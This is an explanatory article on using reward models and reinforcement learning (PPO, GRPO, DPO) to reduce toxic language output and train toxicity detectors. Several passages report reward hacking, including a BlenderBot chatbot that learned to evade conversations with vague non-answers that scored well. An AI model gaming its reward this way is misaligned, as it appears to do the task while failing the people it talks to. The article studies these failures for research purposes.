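# Reinforcement learning and reward models for detecting and reducing toxic and hateful language

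## What are reward models, and how can a score for toxicity train a language system?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A program that plays chess can take its score from the rules, since every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Written language has no such rule. Researchers therefore build a reward model, a second model that reads a text and returns a single number, and training then tries to raise that number. If the number stands for how civil a text is, the method can make a language model less likely to produce insults, slurs and threats. (A language model is a program that writes by predicting one small piece of text, called a token, after another.)

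Researchers also use reinforcement learning to train classifiers, which label people's posts as abusive or harmless. The classifier receives a reward when it chooses the correct label. Both uses depend on human judgments about which texts are toxic, and the people making those judgments need a definition of toxicity.

### Toxic language, hate speech and cyberbullying

Toxic language, hate speech and cyberbullying overlap, and toxic language is the broadest of the three categories. A widely used definition comes from *How it Works* by Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service that Google's Jigsaw unit runs for websites and researchers. It defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and likely to drive someone out of a discussion. Hate speech attacks or demeans people for a group characteristic such as race, religion or sexuality. *Cyberbullying Governance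 on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that hate speech can be subtle or even humorous, and is distinguished by whom it targets. Cyberbullying is repeated, intentional online aggression against a person. Yi and Zubiaga (2022) reviewed 55 detection models and found that definitions vary slightly but commonly include repetition and an imbalance of power.

The sentence "Nobody wants you here" can be toxic language, hate speech or cyberbullying, depending on context. If one stranger posts it to another in a quarrel about football, it is only toxic. If it answers a woman who has just written that she came to the country as a refugee, it is plausibly hate speech as well, because the context makes her origin the reason for the remark. If several pupils send it to one classmate every evening, it is cyberbullying, even if it has nothing to do with a group characteristic. Hateful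 meaning can also be conveyed without slurs or open insults, which researchers call implicit hate. For example, a calm claim that the followers of some religion are less honest than other people demeans a group without using a rude word.

A scoring model that receives only those four words cannot distinguish the three situations. Yi and Zubiaga argue that detecting cyberbullying requires the whole exchange, partly because victims also swear when they defend themselves. But most work in the field scores one text at a time. Huang and colleagues note that many computational studies of "cyberbullying" actually measure offensive or toxic content in single posts, so their scores capture at best toxicity or hate speech, not cyberbullying.

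### From annotated comments to a toxicity classifier

Building a toxicity classifier requires a large set of comments and many people to label them. One much-used public collection, Civil Comments, comes from the archive of a commenting plugin of the same name that shut down in 2017. The comments were posted on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow's description of the dataset. Jigsaw then had crowd workers label them. Raters read each comment and chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic", according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). The collection holds 1.8 million labelled comments, 8% of them toxic. Each comment went to up to ten raters, and a few to more, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes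 Bias in Regression* (2023). The raters did not see the message that a comment was answering, so they would have judged a reply such as "Nobody wants you here" without that context.

The label on each comment is the fraction of raters who found it toxic. If seven of ten did, the label is 0.7. Training shows the classifier a comment, takes its output p, compares p with the label y, and adjusts the model to shrink a penalty called cross-entropy:

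−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

This penalty is smallest when p equals y. The score therefore predicts how many raters would object to a comment, not how bad the comment is. Mild rudeness that every rater recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that raters disagree about.

Perspective API works this way. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe a model that reads raw bytes instead of looking up words in a fixed vocabulary, so misspellings, emoji and mixed languages cause fewer errors. They first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, drawing equally on general web pages in many languages and on a private corpus of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained the production version on 38 million records that human annotators had labelled for toxicity. The model outputs a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along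 with related scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity. The smaller of their two models has about 102 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), far fewer than a modern chatbot, so running it on every comment takes little computation.

According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used its Perspective API since the service launched in 2017, almost two billion times a day. Jigsaw built it for conversations between people, but Lucy Vasserman, who worked on it there, told Tech Brew (2023) that researchers and developers had begun to use it on the output of generative models. Much of the research on detoxifying language models used its scores. The service is due to close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

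Subtracting the toxicity score from 1 turns such a classifier into a reward model. A reply with a toxicity score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.9, and a reply with a score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Civility is only part of what people want from a reply. An empty answer offends nobody and helps nobody, and a pure toxicity score would rate it very well. Developers of chatbots therefore also fit reward models to broader human preferences, in the procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. People find this easier than putting a number on each answer, but training needs numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model:

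P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [ exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) ]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give 69%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how a reward model is trained. The model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that outputs one number, the reward. For each pair in the data, training lowers −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, with the largest adjustments for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

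The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing. A reward model of this kind therefore has no natural point at which a text becomes toxic, whereas a classifier's score of 0.5 at least means that half the raters would object. The reward also mixes civility with whatever else the annotators liked, such as accuracy, length or tone. A developer who wants to use a preference model to reduce abuse has to make sure the comparisons include some abuse for annotators to reject.

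### The objective and its solution

Training could simply push the reward as high as it will go. The trouble is that a reward model is accurate only on texts similar to those it was fitted to. A language model under pressure to raise the score may move to strange texts that score well for no good reason (reward hacking), or repeat one safe sentence whatever the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues give both dangers as reasons for adding a second term, which charges the model for moving away from where it started:

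maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

In this formula, x is a prompt and y is an output. The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, viewed as a rule for choosing outputs, and π₀ is the original model. E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward over the policy's outputs. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the same outputs. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities move further apart. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence.

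This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take over from earlier work:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each output's original probability by exp(reward/β). It then divides by Z(x), the sum of those products over all possible outputs, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model has only two possible replies to a prompt: an insulting one with probability 0.2 and reward 0.1, and a civil one with probability 0.8 and reward 0.9. With β at 0.5, the insult's weight is 0.2 × exp(0.2), or about 0.24, and the civil reply's is 0.8 × exp(1.8), or about 4.84, so the insult has 4.8% of the total. With β at 0.1, the weights are 0.2 × exp(1), or about 0.54, and 0.8 × exp(9), or about 6,482, and the insult's share falls to less than 0.01%.

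| | Probability of the insult | Average reward | KL divergence from the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 20% | 0.74 | 0 |
| β = 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.008% | 0.90 | 0.22 |

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so the formula never removes an output that the original model could produce. Some toxicity can therefore remain even when training fully maximizes the objective. With β at 0.5, a model that never insulted anyone would earn a reward of 0.9 and lose 0.11 to the divergence penalty, for a total of 0.79. The model that keeps the insult at 4.8% has a higher total, 0.81. How far toxicity falls depends on β as well as on the reward, and a developer who lowers β to suppress more of it also weakens the protection against reward hacking.

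### PPO, GRPO and DPO

With only two possible replies, the solution is easy to compute by hand. A real model has far too many possible replies to compute the sum Z(x), so training has to approximate the solution. Most work on toxicity uses one of three algorithms to do this.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write outputs, scores them, and nudges up the probability of tokens that led to better results than expected. The margin over expectation is called the advantage, A. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several training steps on each batch of outputs without wrecking the policy, and their solution was to maximise a clipped quantity:

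min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), with ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

The ratio ρ is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the batch. If ε is 0.2 and the token was a good one, raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit, so one lucky sample cannot change the model much. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores rescaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the version without any limit. Language training adds the KL penalty, usually by subtracting it from the reward at each token. Clipping limits a single update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the original model. PPO's main drawback is that it needs a value network, an additional model that estimates the expected reward used to calculate the advantage. According to *A Technical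 Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), this network is often the same size as the policy itself.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the value network. For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's own average:

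Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the group ) / standard deviation of the group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) calculates each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four replies have rewards of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the three civil replies each get an advantage of +0.58 and the insult gets −1.73. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the training loss. It also needs many samples, and DeepSeek drew 64 per question for its mathematics model. When every reply in a group has the same reward, all advantages are zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the group contributes nothing except through the KL term. Rewards of 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.97 produce the same advantages as the group with the insult, so once a model is nearly always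 civil, GRPO can amplify score differences that no human reader would notice.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) plus β · log Z(x). In the two-reply example with β at 0.5, the log-ratio term is 0.087 for the civil reply and −0.713 for the insult. They differ by exactly 0.8, the gap between the two rewards. Since the Bradley-Terry formula uses only such gaps, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, the sum that nobody can compute cancels out. What remains is a loss that ordinary supervised training can minimise over pairs of better and worse answers:

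−log σ( β · log[ π(winner) / π₀(winner) ] − β · log[ π(loser) / π₀(loser) ] )

To reduce toxicity, a developer collects pairs of replies to the same prompt, one civil and one insulting, and people or a toxicity classifier choose the better one. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and found DPO better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of generated text, and as good or better at summarising and single-turn dialogue. A drawback of DPO is that the pairs are usually fixed in advance, so the training does not react to new kinds of bad output that the model develops along the way. DeepSeek's experiments in mathematics suggest that this can matter. In a simpler method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, fresh samples from the model as it trained worked about as well as samples from the starting model early on, and clearly better later.

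### Measuring toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts

To test these methods, researchers need a standard way to provoke toxic text and count it. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the test that much of the later work uses. They took sentences from a collection of web pages linked on Reddit and scored them with Perspective. Because toxic sentences are rare, they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale. They then used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. This gave them about 100,000 prompts, averaging just under 12 tokens. About 22,000 of the prompts themselves scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity.

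A model under test writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long, and Perspective scores them all. Gehman and colleagues report two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and shows how toxic the worst output tends to be. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. OpenAI's GPT-3, then a new model, scored 0.75 and 87% on toxic prompts, and still scored 0.52 and 50% on non-toxic ones. The four other models tested, all from between 2018 and 2020, had similar scores.

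If the samples are independent, a prompt that draws a toxic continuation only 2.7% of the time has an even chance of producing at least one in 25, so the 50% does not mean that half of GPT-3's continuations were toxic. The measure is therefore strict and slow to show improvement. In the two-reply example, the original model produces insults 20% of the time and has a 99.6% chance of producing at least one in 25 tries. Training at β = 0.5 cuts the rate of insults to a quarter of what it was, but the chance of at least one is still 71%. At β = 0.1, that chance falls to 0.2%. A method can thus remove most toxic output and still look mediocre on toxicity probability, and comparing this measure between two papers means little unless both drew the same number of samples.

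### Suppressing toxic output and detecting toxic input

In all the examples so far, the policy generates text, and the reward depends on how toxic that text is. The same objective and algorithms can also train a detector. The prompt is then someone else's comment, and the policy outputs a label, sometimes after a passage of written reasoning. A simple reward is 1 if the label matches the human annotators' label and 0 if it does not. Computing the reward often requires no learned model, since a short program can compare two labels.

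A model being trained to write changes the texts that the scorer has to judge, and can drift towards those it misjudges. The scorer may already be less accurate on machine-written text. RealToxicityPrompts compared Perspective's scores with ratings by three of its own researchers for 100 web documents and 100 outputs of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. The two agreed in 88% of cases for the web documents and 80% for the machine text, and the correlation fell from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but one would expect such a drop from a classifier built on people's comments. A model being trained to detect toxicity cannot alter the comments it reads, but it is vulnerable to bad labels, because it is rewarded for agreeing with the annotators even where they were careless or prejudiced.

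Mistakes also affect different people. When the scorer wrongly flags a harmless sentence during a writer's training, the chatbot becomes a little blander or avoids a subject, whereas when a detector does so, a real person's comment is held for a moderator or removed. A missed insult reaches a reader in either case, but misses are a particular danger for detectors because most real comments are harmless. In Civil Comments, where 8% of comments are toxic, a detector that labelled everything harmless would earn the simple reward 92% of the time, so anyone who trains one has to rebalance the data or give a larger reward for catching abuse than for correctly passing harmless comments.

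## How does reinforcement learning make a model's output less toxic?

A language model writes continuations of many prompts, a toxicity classifier scores them, and training makes the less toxic ones more likely. Researchers have tried this since 2019, mostly on models that are small by today's standards, and measured toxicity has usually fallen a long way. It is harder to preserve the model's ability to write normal, varied text during training. Much of the later work concerns where in a text to assign the reward.

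### One training step

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, give a complete recipe, which they call Reinforce-Detoxify. They used it on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. One step of training runs as follows:

1. Draw a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts.
2. Let the model write up to 20 tokens. It samples its words at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different continuations.
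3. Score the continuation with a toxicity classifier. Civil text earns a positive reward and toxic text a negative one.
4. Subtract the KL penalty, β · log( π / π₀ ), for that continuation.
5. Compare the result with a baseline, and use PPO to raise or lower the probability of the tokens the model wrote.

Suppose the classifier gives a sampled continuation a reward of 0.9, and the model is now 7.4 times as likely to write it as the original GPT-2 was. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 and the net reward is 0.7. For the baseline, Faal and colleagues replaced PPO's value network with the net reward of a second continuation, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable token. If that net reward is 0.5, the sampled continuation has an advantage of +0.2, and PPO makes each of its tokens somewhat more likely, with the clipping limit set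 at 10%.

β changes during training. Faal and colleagues set a target of 18 for the KL divergence, and after each batch they raised β by up to 1% if the divergence was above the target or lowered it by up to 1% if it was below. This target is a loose limit, since a divergence of 18 over 20 tokens allows a typical continuation to become about 66 million times as likely as it was originally, or roughly 2.5 times as likely per token.

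### Toxicity as one reward among several

The approach began with chatbots. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019), Saleh, Jaques and colleagues believed they were the first to use reinforcement learning against toxicity in open-ended conversation. They took a chatbot trained on 109,000 Reddit conversations and had it talk to a frozen copy of itself. They kept these exchanges to three turns each because longer ones tended to wander off topic. Five scores could serve as rewards: positive sentiment, asking questions, not repeating itself, staying close to what the other speaker had said, and low toxicity. The toxicity score came from a simple statistical classifier they had trained on 160,000 labelled comments.

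The original chatbot swore in 1.5% of its replies to 10,000 test messages. Training it on the toxicity reward cut that rate by more than two thirds. But swear words are the easiest kind of toxicity to remove, and counting them misses hateful replies in polite language.

Saleh and colleagues compared two ways of applying the reward. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO, adjusted the probability of each word. Their own method also adjusted an internal summary from which the chatbot generates the whole reply. The two methods reduced toxicity equally well, but theirs was better at preventing repetition. Their explanation is that toxicity depends closely on word choice, whereas detecting repetition requires looking at the whole reply.

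They also recruited 100 crowd workers to chat with the bots and rate them on four seven-point scales. When training combined all five rewards, REINFORCE produced a bot with a total rating of 13.84, slightly below the 14.27 of the chatbot it started from. Their own method reached 14.49. They give no margins of error, and the 0.22 gap between their bot and the original, on a scale that runs to 28, could easily be chance. The ratings seem to show only that the less toxic bot was about as pleasant to talk to as the original.

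The same group then trained on conversations with real people. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020), they computed about 30 candidate rewards, including one from the same toxicity classifier, and kept the eight that best matched users' upvotes and downvotes. Selecting rewards this way left out toxicity, and the researchers instead dealt with bad language by deleting profanity from the training data.

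The experiment by Jaques and colleagues matters here mainly because it tested the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the bot began producing sentences such as "where did you say to me?", and users gave it 8.70 out of a possible 35. A version with the penalty got 12.18, and the original chatbot, which had no reinforcement learning, got 16.03. The researchers suspected that the trained bots had narrowed their conversation to the few topics that had earned high rewards in a small dataset. Similar narrowing appears in later work.

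### Reinforce-Detoxify and its reward model

Toxicity classifiers often give high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mention frequently attacked groups. A model trained against such a classifier could learn to avoid mentioning those groups altogether. Faal and colleagues tried to design a reward model that prevents this.

The reward model is based on BERT, a network of 110 million parameters that reads text but does not generate it. It was trained on six tasks using the Civil Comments collection. One task was to classify whether a comment is toxic, and another was to identify the type of toxicity, such as a threat, an insult or an attack on identity. The other four were to detect which genders, religions, races and sexual orientations a comment mentions. All six tasks share the same network except for its final layer. Training the network to detect mentions of Muslims, for example,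 separately from toxicity is meant to make it less likely to confuse the two. Training began with two rounds on the five harder tasks, followed by three rounds on all six. Only the output for the toxic-or-not task serves as the reward.

For the binary toxicity task, Faal and colleagues labeled a comment toxic if at least half the raters objected to it and non-toxic if none did. This gave them 144,334 toxic and 1,264,764 non-toxic comments, and left out roughly 396,000 to which some raters objected, but fewer than half. Guidance would help a reward model most on these omitted comments.

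The extra tasks made the classifier more accurate. It found 90% of toxic comments, compared with 71% for a version trained on toxicity alone, and 89% of the comments it flagged were toxic, compared with 83%. These figures cover all comments together, and the paper gives no separate rate of false alarms for harmless comments that mention a group. It also reports no comparison with a language model trained against the single-task classifier. The better accuracy is therefore well supported, but the reduction in bias is still mostly a design goal.

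To test the language model, Faal and colleagues set aside 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic prompts, sampled 20 continuations of each, and scored them with Perspective. They compared their method with three others. DAPT continues ordinary training on non-toxic text. PPLM uses a small classifier to shift the model's internal activations while it writes. DExperts adjusts each word's probability using two more models, one trained on civil text and one on toxic text.

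| Method | Average maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Average maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, unchanged | 0.642 | 70.0% | 0.357 | 23.4% |
| DAPT | 0.487 | 45.4% | 0.287 | 13.9% |
| PPLM | 0.606 | 65.7% | 0.426 | 33.7% |
| DExperts | 0.684 | 66.8% | 0.343 | 21.6% |
| Reinforce-Detoxify | 0.174 | 4.0% | 0.118 | 0.5% |

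The drop from 70% to 4% is large, and it is somewhat more convincing because the test used a different scorer from training, though both scorers trace back to Jigsaw. The comparison with the other methods is less convincing. DExperts hardly helps here, and on toxic prompts its average maximum toxicity is higher than unchanged GPT-2's. Other researchers have found that it cuts the toxicity probability of a larger GPT-2 from 52% to about 13% on non-toxic prompts. Either DExperts does badly on the smallest GPT-2 or this version was poorly tuned, and either way Reinforce-Detoxify's lead probably looks bigger than it should.

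Faal and colleagues also used prompts from BOLD, a collection of sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different genders, races and religions. The original GPT-2's toxicity probability was between 37% and 52%, depending on the group. After training, it was between 1.8% and 3.4%, and was highest for Asian Americans. The drop is encouraging, but a model can score well on this test by changing the subject. One of the paper's sample prompts is about two Asian girls talking, and the trained model continues it with text about a film studio and "the remaining key players in the project".

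The paper measures fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a language model can predict the text more easily. After training, perplexity stayed within about 10% of the original for the gender and race prompts. Training reduced fluency most on the religion prompts, where perplexity rose by a third, from 71 to 95. The paper also reports that diversity was preserved but gives no figures.

Finally, Faal and colleagues repeated the training without the KL penalty. The resulting text was inoffensive, but it was no longer English. One continuation ends in "cour cour cour cour", and another keeps repeating the phrase "with the relationship".

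### Where the reward falls

In Reinforce-Detoxify, the classifier gives one score for the whole continuation. If 19 of the 20 tokens are harmless and one is a slur, all 20 become less likely. The harmless words become likely again because they also appear in civil continuations, but only after many samples. Researchers call the difficulty of working out which tokens caused the score the credit assignment problem, and several groups have tried to solve it by giving rewards earlier and more often.

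**After each sentence.** Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had Perspective score the text again each time the model finished a sentence. The reward for a sentence is the score before it minus the score after it:

reward for sentence j = toxicity( sentences 1 to j − 1 ) − toxicity( sentences 1 to j )

Suppose a text's toxicity score is 0.05 after its first sentence, 0.60 after its second and 0.55 after its third. If an empty text scores zero and each sentence's reward is the previous score minus the new one, the rewards are −0.05, −0.55 and +0.05, so the second sentence receives nearly all of the penalty. These rewards add up to −0.55, while the ordinary reward for the whole text would be 1 − 0.55, or 0.45. The two totals differ by exactly 1 for any text, because the intermediate scores cancel out. Scoring each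 sentence therefore gives the model earlier feedback on where it went wrong without changing which texts are best.

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large with either a reward for each sentence or a single reward for the whole text, keeping everything else equal. The sentence reward reduced toxicity faster and further, to 0.081 compared with 0.130, and barely changed perplexity. The whole-text reward raised perplexity by more than a fifth, probably because it also made harmless words near toxic ones less likely. The sentence reward requires more calls to the classifier for each text.

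**After each token.** Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, went down to single tokens with a method called TOLE. They begin with Bayes' rule. If c stands for "the text is civil", then the probability of the next token in a civil text is

P( token | text so far, c ) ∝ [ P( c | text with token ) / P( c | text so far ) ] · P( token | text so far )

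The last factor is the original language model. The fraction in brackets shows how much the new token changes the probability that the text is civil. Li and colleagues therefore reward each token for the change it causes, whatever the probability was before. They use the difference between the two probabilities instead of their ratio, and pass it through the logistic function. A token that changes nothing gets 0.5, and one that lowers the probability of civility by 0.55 gets 0.37. After this step the rewards no longer add up to a whole-text score, so unlike the sentence rewards, they slightly alter the goal of training.

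Rewarding every token also gives the model more chances to learn the classifier's quirks. To counter this, Li and colleagues sort the rewards into bands and add random noise within each band. The rewards still separate good tokens from bad ones, but tiny differences in score carry no information. In their sentiment-control experiments, both accuracy and text diversity fell without this step. They still worry about reward hacking when the classifier is too simple, and suggest combining several rewards.

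In *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (Cao, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a second language model acts as a critic, marking toxic passages in the output based on a written definition of toxicity and three examples. Tokens in those passages get their own reward, weighted half as much as the usual Perspective score for the whole text, which is still given at the end. With GPT-2 large as the writer and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the critic, toxicity probability fell to 0.7%, compared with 4.4% for PPO with the whole-text score alone. To test whether any extra reward would have the same effect, Cao and colleagues assigned the critic's rewards to random tokens, and the benefit disappeared. The critic's rewards still outperformed ordinary PPO when used without the final Perspective score.

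Each cell in the table below shows the result before and after training. Diversity is the share of short word sequences that are not repeats, so higher is better.

| Work and place of the reward | Model | Test | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faal and colleagues, whole text | GPT-2, 124M | 2,000 non-toxic prompts, 20 samples | 0.357 → 0.118 | 23.4% → 0.5% | 71–84 → 74–95 (BOLD prompts) | not reported |
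| Wu and colleagues, whole text | GPT-2 large | RealToxicityPrompts, 4 samples | 0.192 → 0.130 | not reported | 9.58 → 11.75 | 0.931 → 0.926 |
| Wu and colleagues, each sentence | GPT-2 large | same | 0.192 → 0.081 | not reported | 9.58 → 9.77 | 0.931 → 0.932 |
| Li and colleagues, each token | GPT-2 large | 10,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 samples | 0.527 → 0.206 | 52.0% → 10.5% | 11.31 → 15.45 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
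| Cao and colleagues, critic | GPT-2 large | 10,000 non-toxic prompts, 25 samples | 0.527 → 0.133 | 52.0% → 0.7% | 11.31 → 11.72 | 0.85 → 0.80 |
| Cao and colleagues, critic | Llama 2, 7B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.409 → 0.176 | 30.9% → 3.7% | not reported | 0.77 → 0.82 |

Most of these rows cannot be ranked against each other. The tests use different numbers of samples, which is one reason GPT-2 large starts at 0.192 in one test and 0.527 in another. In the Llama 2 row, the starting model already had instructions to avoid toxicity and an example to follow.

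The results also depend on which classifier scores toxicity. Wu and colleagues and Cao and colleagues used Perspective both to reward the model and to test it, so their figures partly measure how well the model learned to satisfy Perspective. Li and colleagues trained against a different classifier. Their results look worse than the critic's on the same kind of test, but their plain PPO baseline also looks worse, with a toxicity probability of 13.0% compared with the 4.4% that Cao and colleagues report. That 8.6-point gap between two runs of supposedly the same baseline is larger than the 2.5 points by which TOLE beat PPO.

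Comparisons within one paper are safer, and in all three papers denser rewards gave lower toxicity and better fluency than a single score. Cao and colleagues also repeated the test of Wu and colleagues and measured toxicity of 0.050 with their critic, compared with 0.081 for sentence rewards. Li and colleagues tried their model on story-writing prompts unseen in training, and toxicity probability fell from 61% to 8%, so the effect extends beyond the half-sentences of RealToxicityPrompts.

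### A chatbot that reads the conversation

All of these rewards depend only on what the model has just written. That is not enough in a conversation, where "Yes, I agree completely" is hateful in reply to a claim that some group should not exist. In *Mitigating Toxicity in Dialogue Agents through Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Villate-Castillo, Sanz and Del Ser built a reward model for such cases and used it on the 90-million-parameter version of Facebook's chatbot BlenderBot.

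The reward model works in two stages. The first uses a simple formula to combine scores from Perspective, which detects open toxicity, and a classifier called ToxiGen HateBERT, which detects implicit hate. Using both makes sense because HateBERT was right 87% of the time on a test of implicit hate, compared with 62% for Perspective, while Perspective did better on ordinary toxic comments. If the combined score doesn't flag the reply as toxic, a third classifier, which was right in 87% of test cases, checks the reply along with the conversation so far. The final reward is −1 for a toxic reply and +1 for any other.

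They also needed messages that would draw toxic replies from the chatbot. They narrowed 139 million comments from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board down to 1.5 million and fed these to BlenderBot. About 15.4% drew a toxic reply. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations with good answers reduced this only to 14.1%, which left about 210,000 comments to use in reinforcement learning.

PPO did considerably more. On the test messages, the share of toxic replies started at 23.9%. In the best run it fell to 4.9%. The details of the set-up made a clear difference:

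| Share of prompts that provoke toxicity | How the chatbot chose words in training | Toxic replies after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | always the most probable | 10.9% |
| 20% | random sampling | 4.9% |
| 50% | always the most probable | 5.9% |

A likely reason is that when a chatbot always gives its most probable reply, its other toxic replies never come up during training, so training cannot reduce them. Sampling replies and using a larger share of provocative prompts both make more of them come up.

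Automatic scores for coherence and grammar rose slightly in every run. The chatbot learned most of what it needed in the first 10 to 20 of 100 rounds. Villate-Castillo and colleagues noticed that after that, it increasingly ignored what people had said and kept answering that it was not sure what they were talking about. Such an answer is grammatical, coherent and never toxic, so it would score highly on every measure they used. A measure of diversity across replies would have caught the problem, but they did not report one. The paper also describes no separate toxicity scorer for the test, so the 4.9% seems to come from the same classifiers that supplied the reward.

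### The Hugging Face recipe and larger models

Villate-Castillo and colleagues first considered TRL, a Hugging Face software library, but decided against it because of its KL penalty. A true KL divergence is never negative, but an estimate from samples can be, and with models of BlenderBot's type the estimate became increasingly negative. Because the penalty is subtracted from the reward, a negative estimate rewarded the model for drifting from its original behavior.

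Hugging Face's TRL guide, *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO*, covers three GPT-2-style text-completion models with 125 million, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters. It uses only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3, because a model learns little from prompts it already completes politely. For the reward, Hugging Face tried several versions of a hate speech classifier's output and found that training ran most smoothly with the raw score for "neutral", before its conversion into a probability. A probability barely changes once it is near 1, whereas the raw score can keep rising, which helps the model learn but also means it can always get more reward.

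The test used 400 toxic comments as prompts and measured the average toxicity of the next 30 tokens.

| Parameters | Average toxicity before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 0.163 | 0.115 | 29% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.188 | 0.092 | 51% |
| 6 billion | 0.170 | 0.151 | 11% |

The difference for the 6-billion-parameter model could be due to chance, because scores vary so much from one text to another that its standard error is about 0.02, roughly the size of the difference. The improvement in the 2.7-billion-parameter model is about five times its standard error and is certainly not due to chance.

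Hugging Face reports that the largest models were "quite hard to train" and that their output could collapse if the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, was too high. Larger batches made training smoother and the results better. Training also could not change the early layers of the 6-billion-parameter model, because Hugging Face had it share them with the frozen original to fit both on one graphics card. The result therefore does not show that the method stops working at that size, and the guide suggests sharing fewer layers to improve it.

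### What small, older models can show

The newest model in these experiments is Llama 2, from 2023. Most of the models were trained only to continue web text, and they readily produce toxic text. The chatbots people use now have had much more training before anyone measures their toxicity, so the percentages in the tables don't show how toxic a current model is or how much this kind of reinforcement learning would improve it.

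The failures probably carry over to larger models better than the percentages do. A reward for low toxicity favours any inoffensive text, including nonsense and evasion, whatever the model's size. A larger model's evasions would presumably be smoother, which might make the problem harder to notice.

Cao and colleagues provide some direct evidence on model size by having Llama 2 act as its own critic. Given instructions and an example, the model had a toxicity probability of 30.9%. PPO with a single score lowered this to 12.5%, and using the critic's rewards lowered it to 3.7%. The methods ranked in the same order on GPT-2 large, which is about one-ninth the size. The critic requires extra computation, but the method still outperformed plain PPO when both used the same amount. Cao and colleagues expect a fixed critic to work less well as the model generating the text improves, and suggest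 training the critic too.

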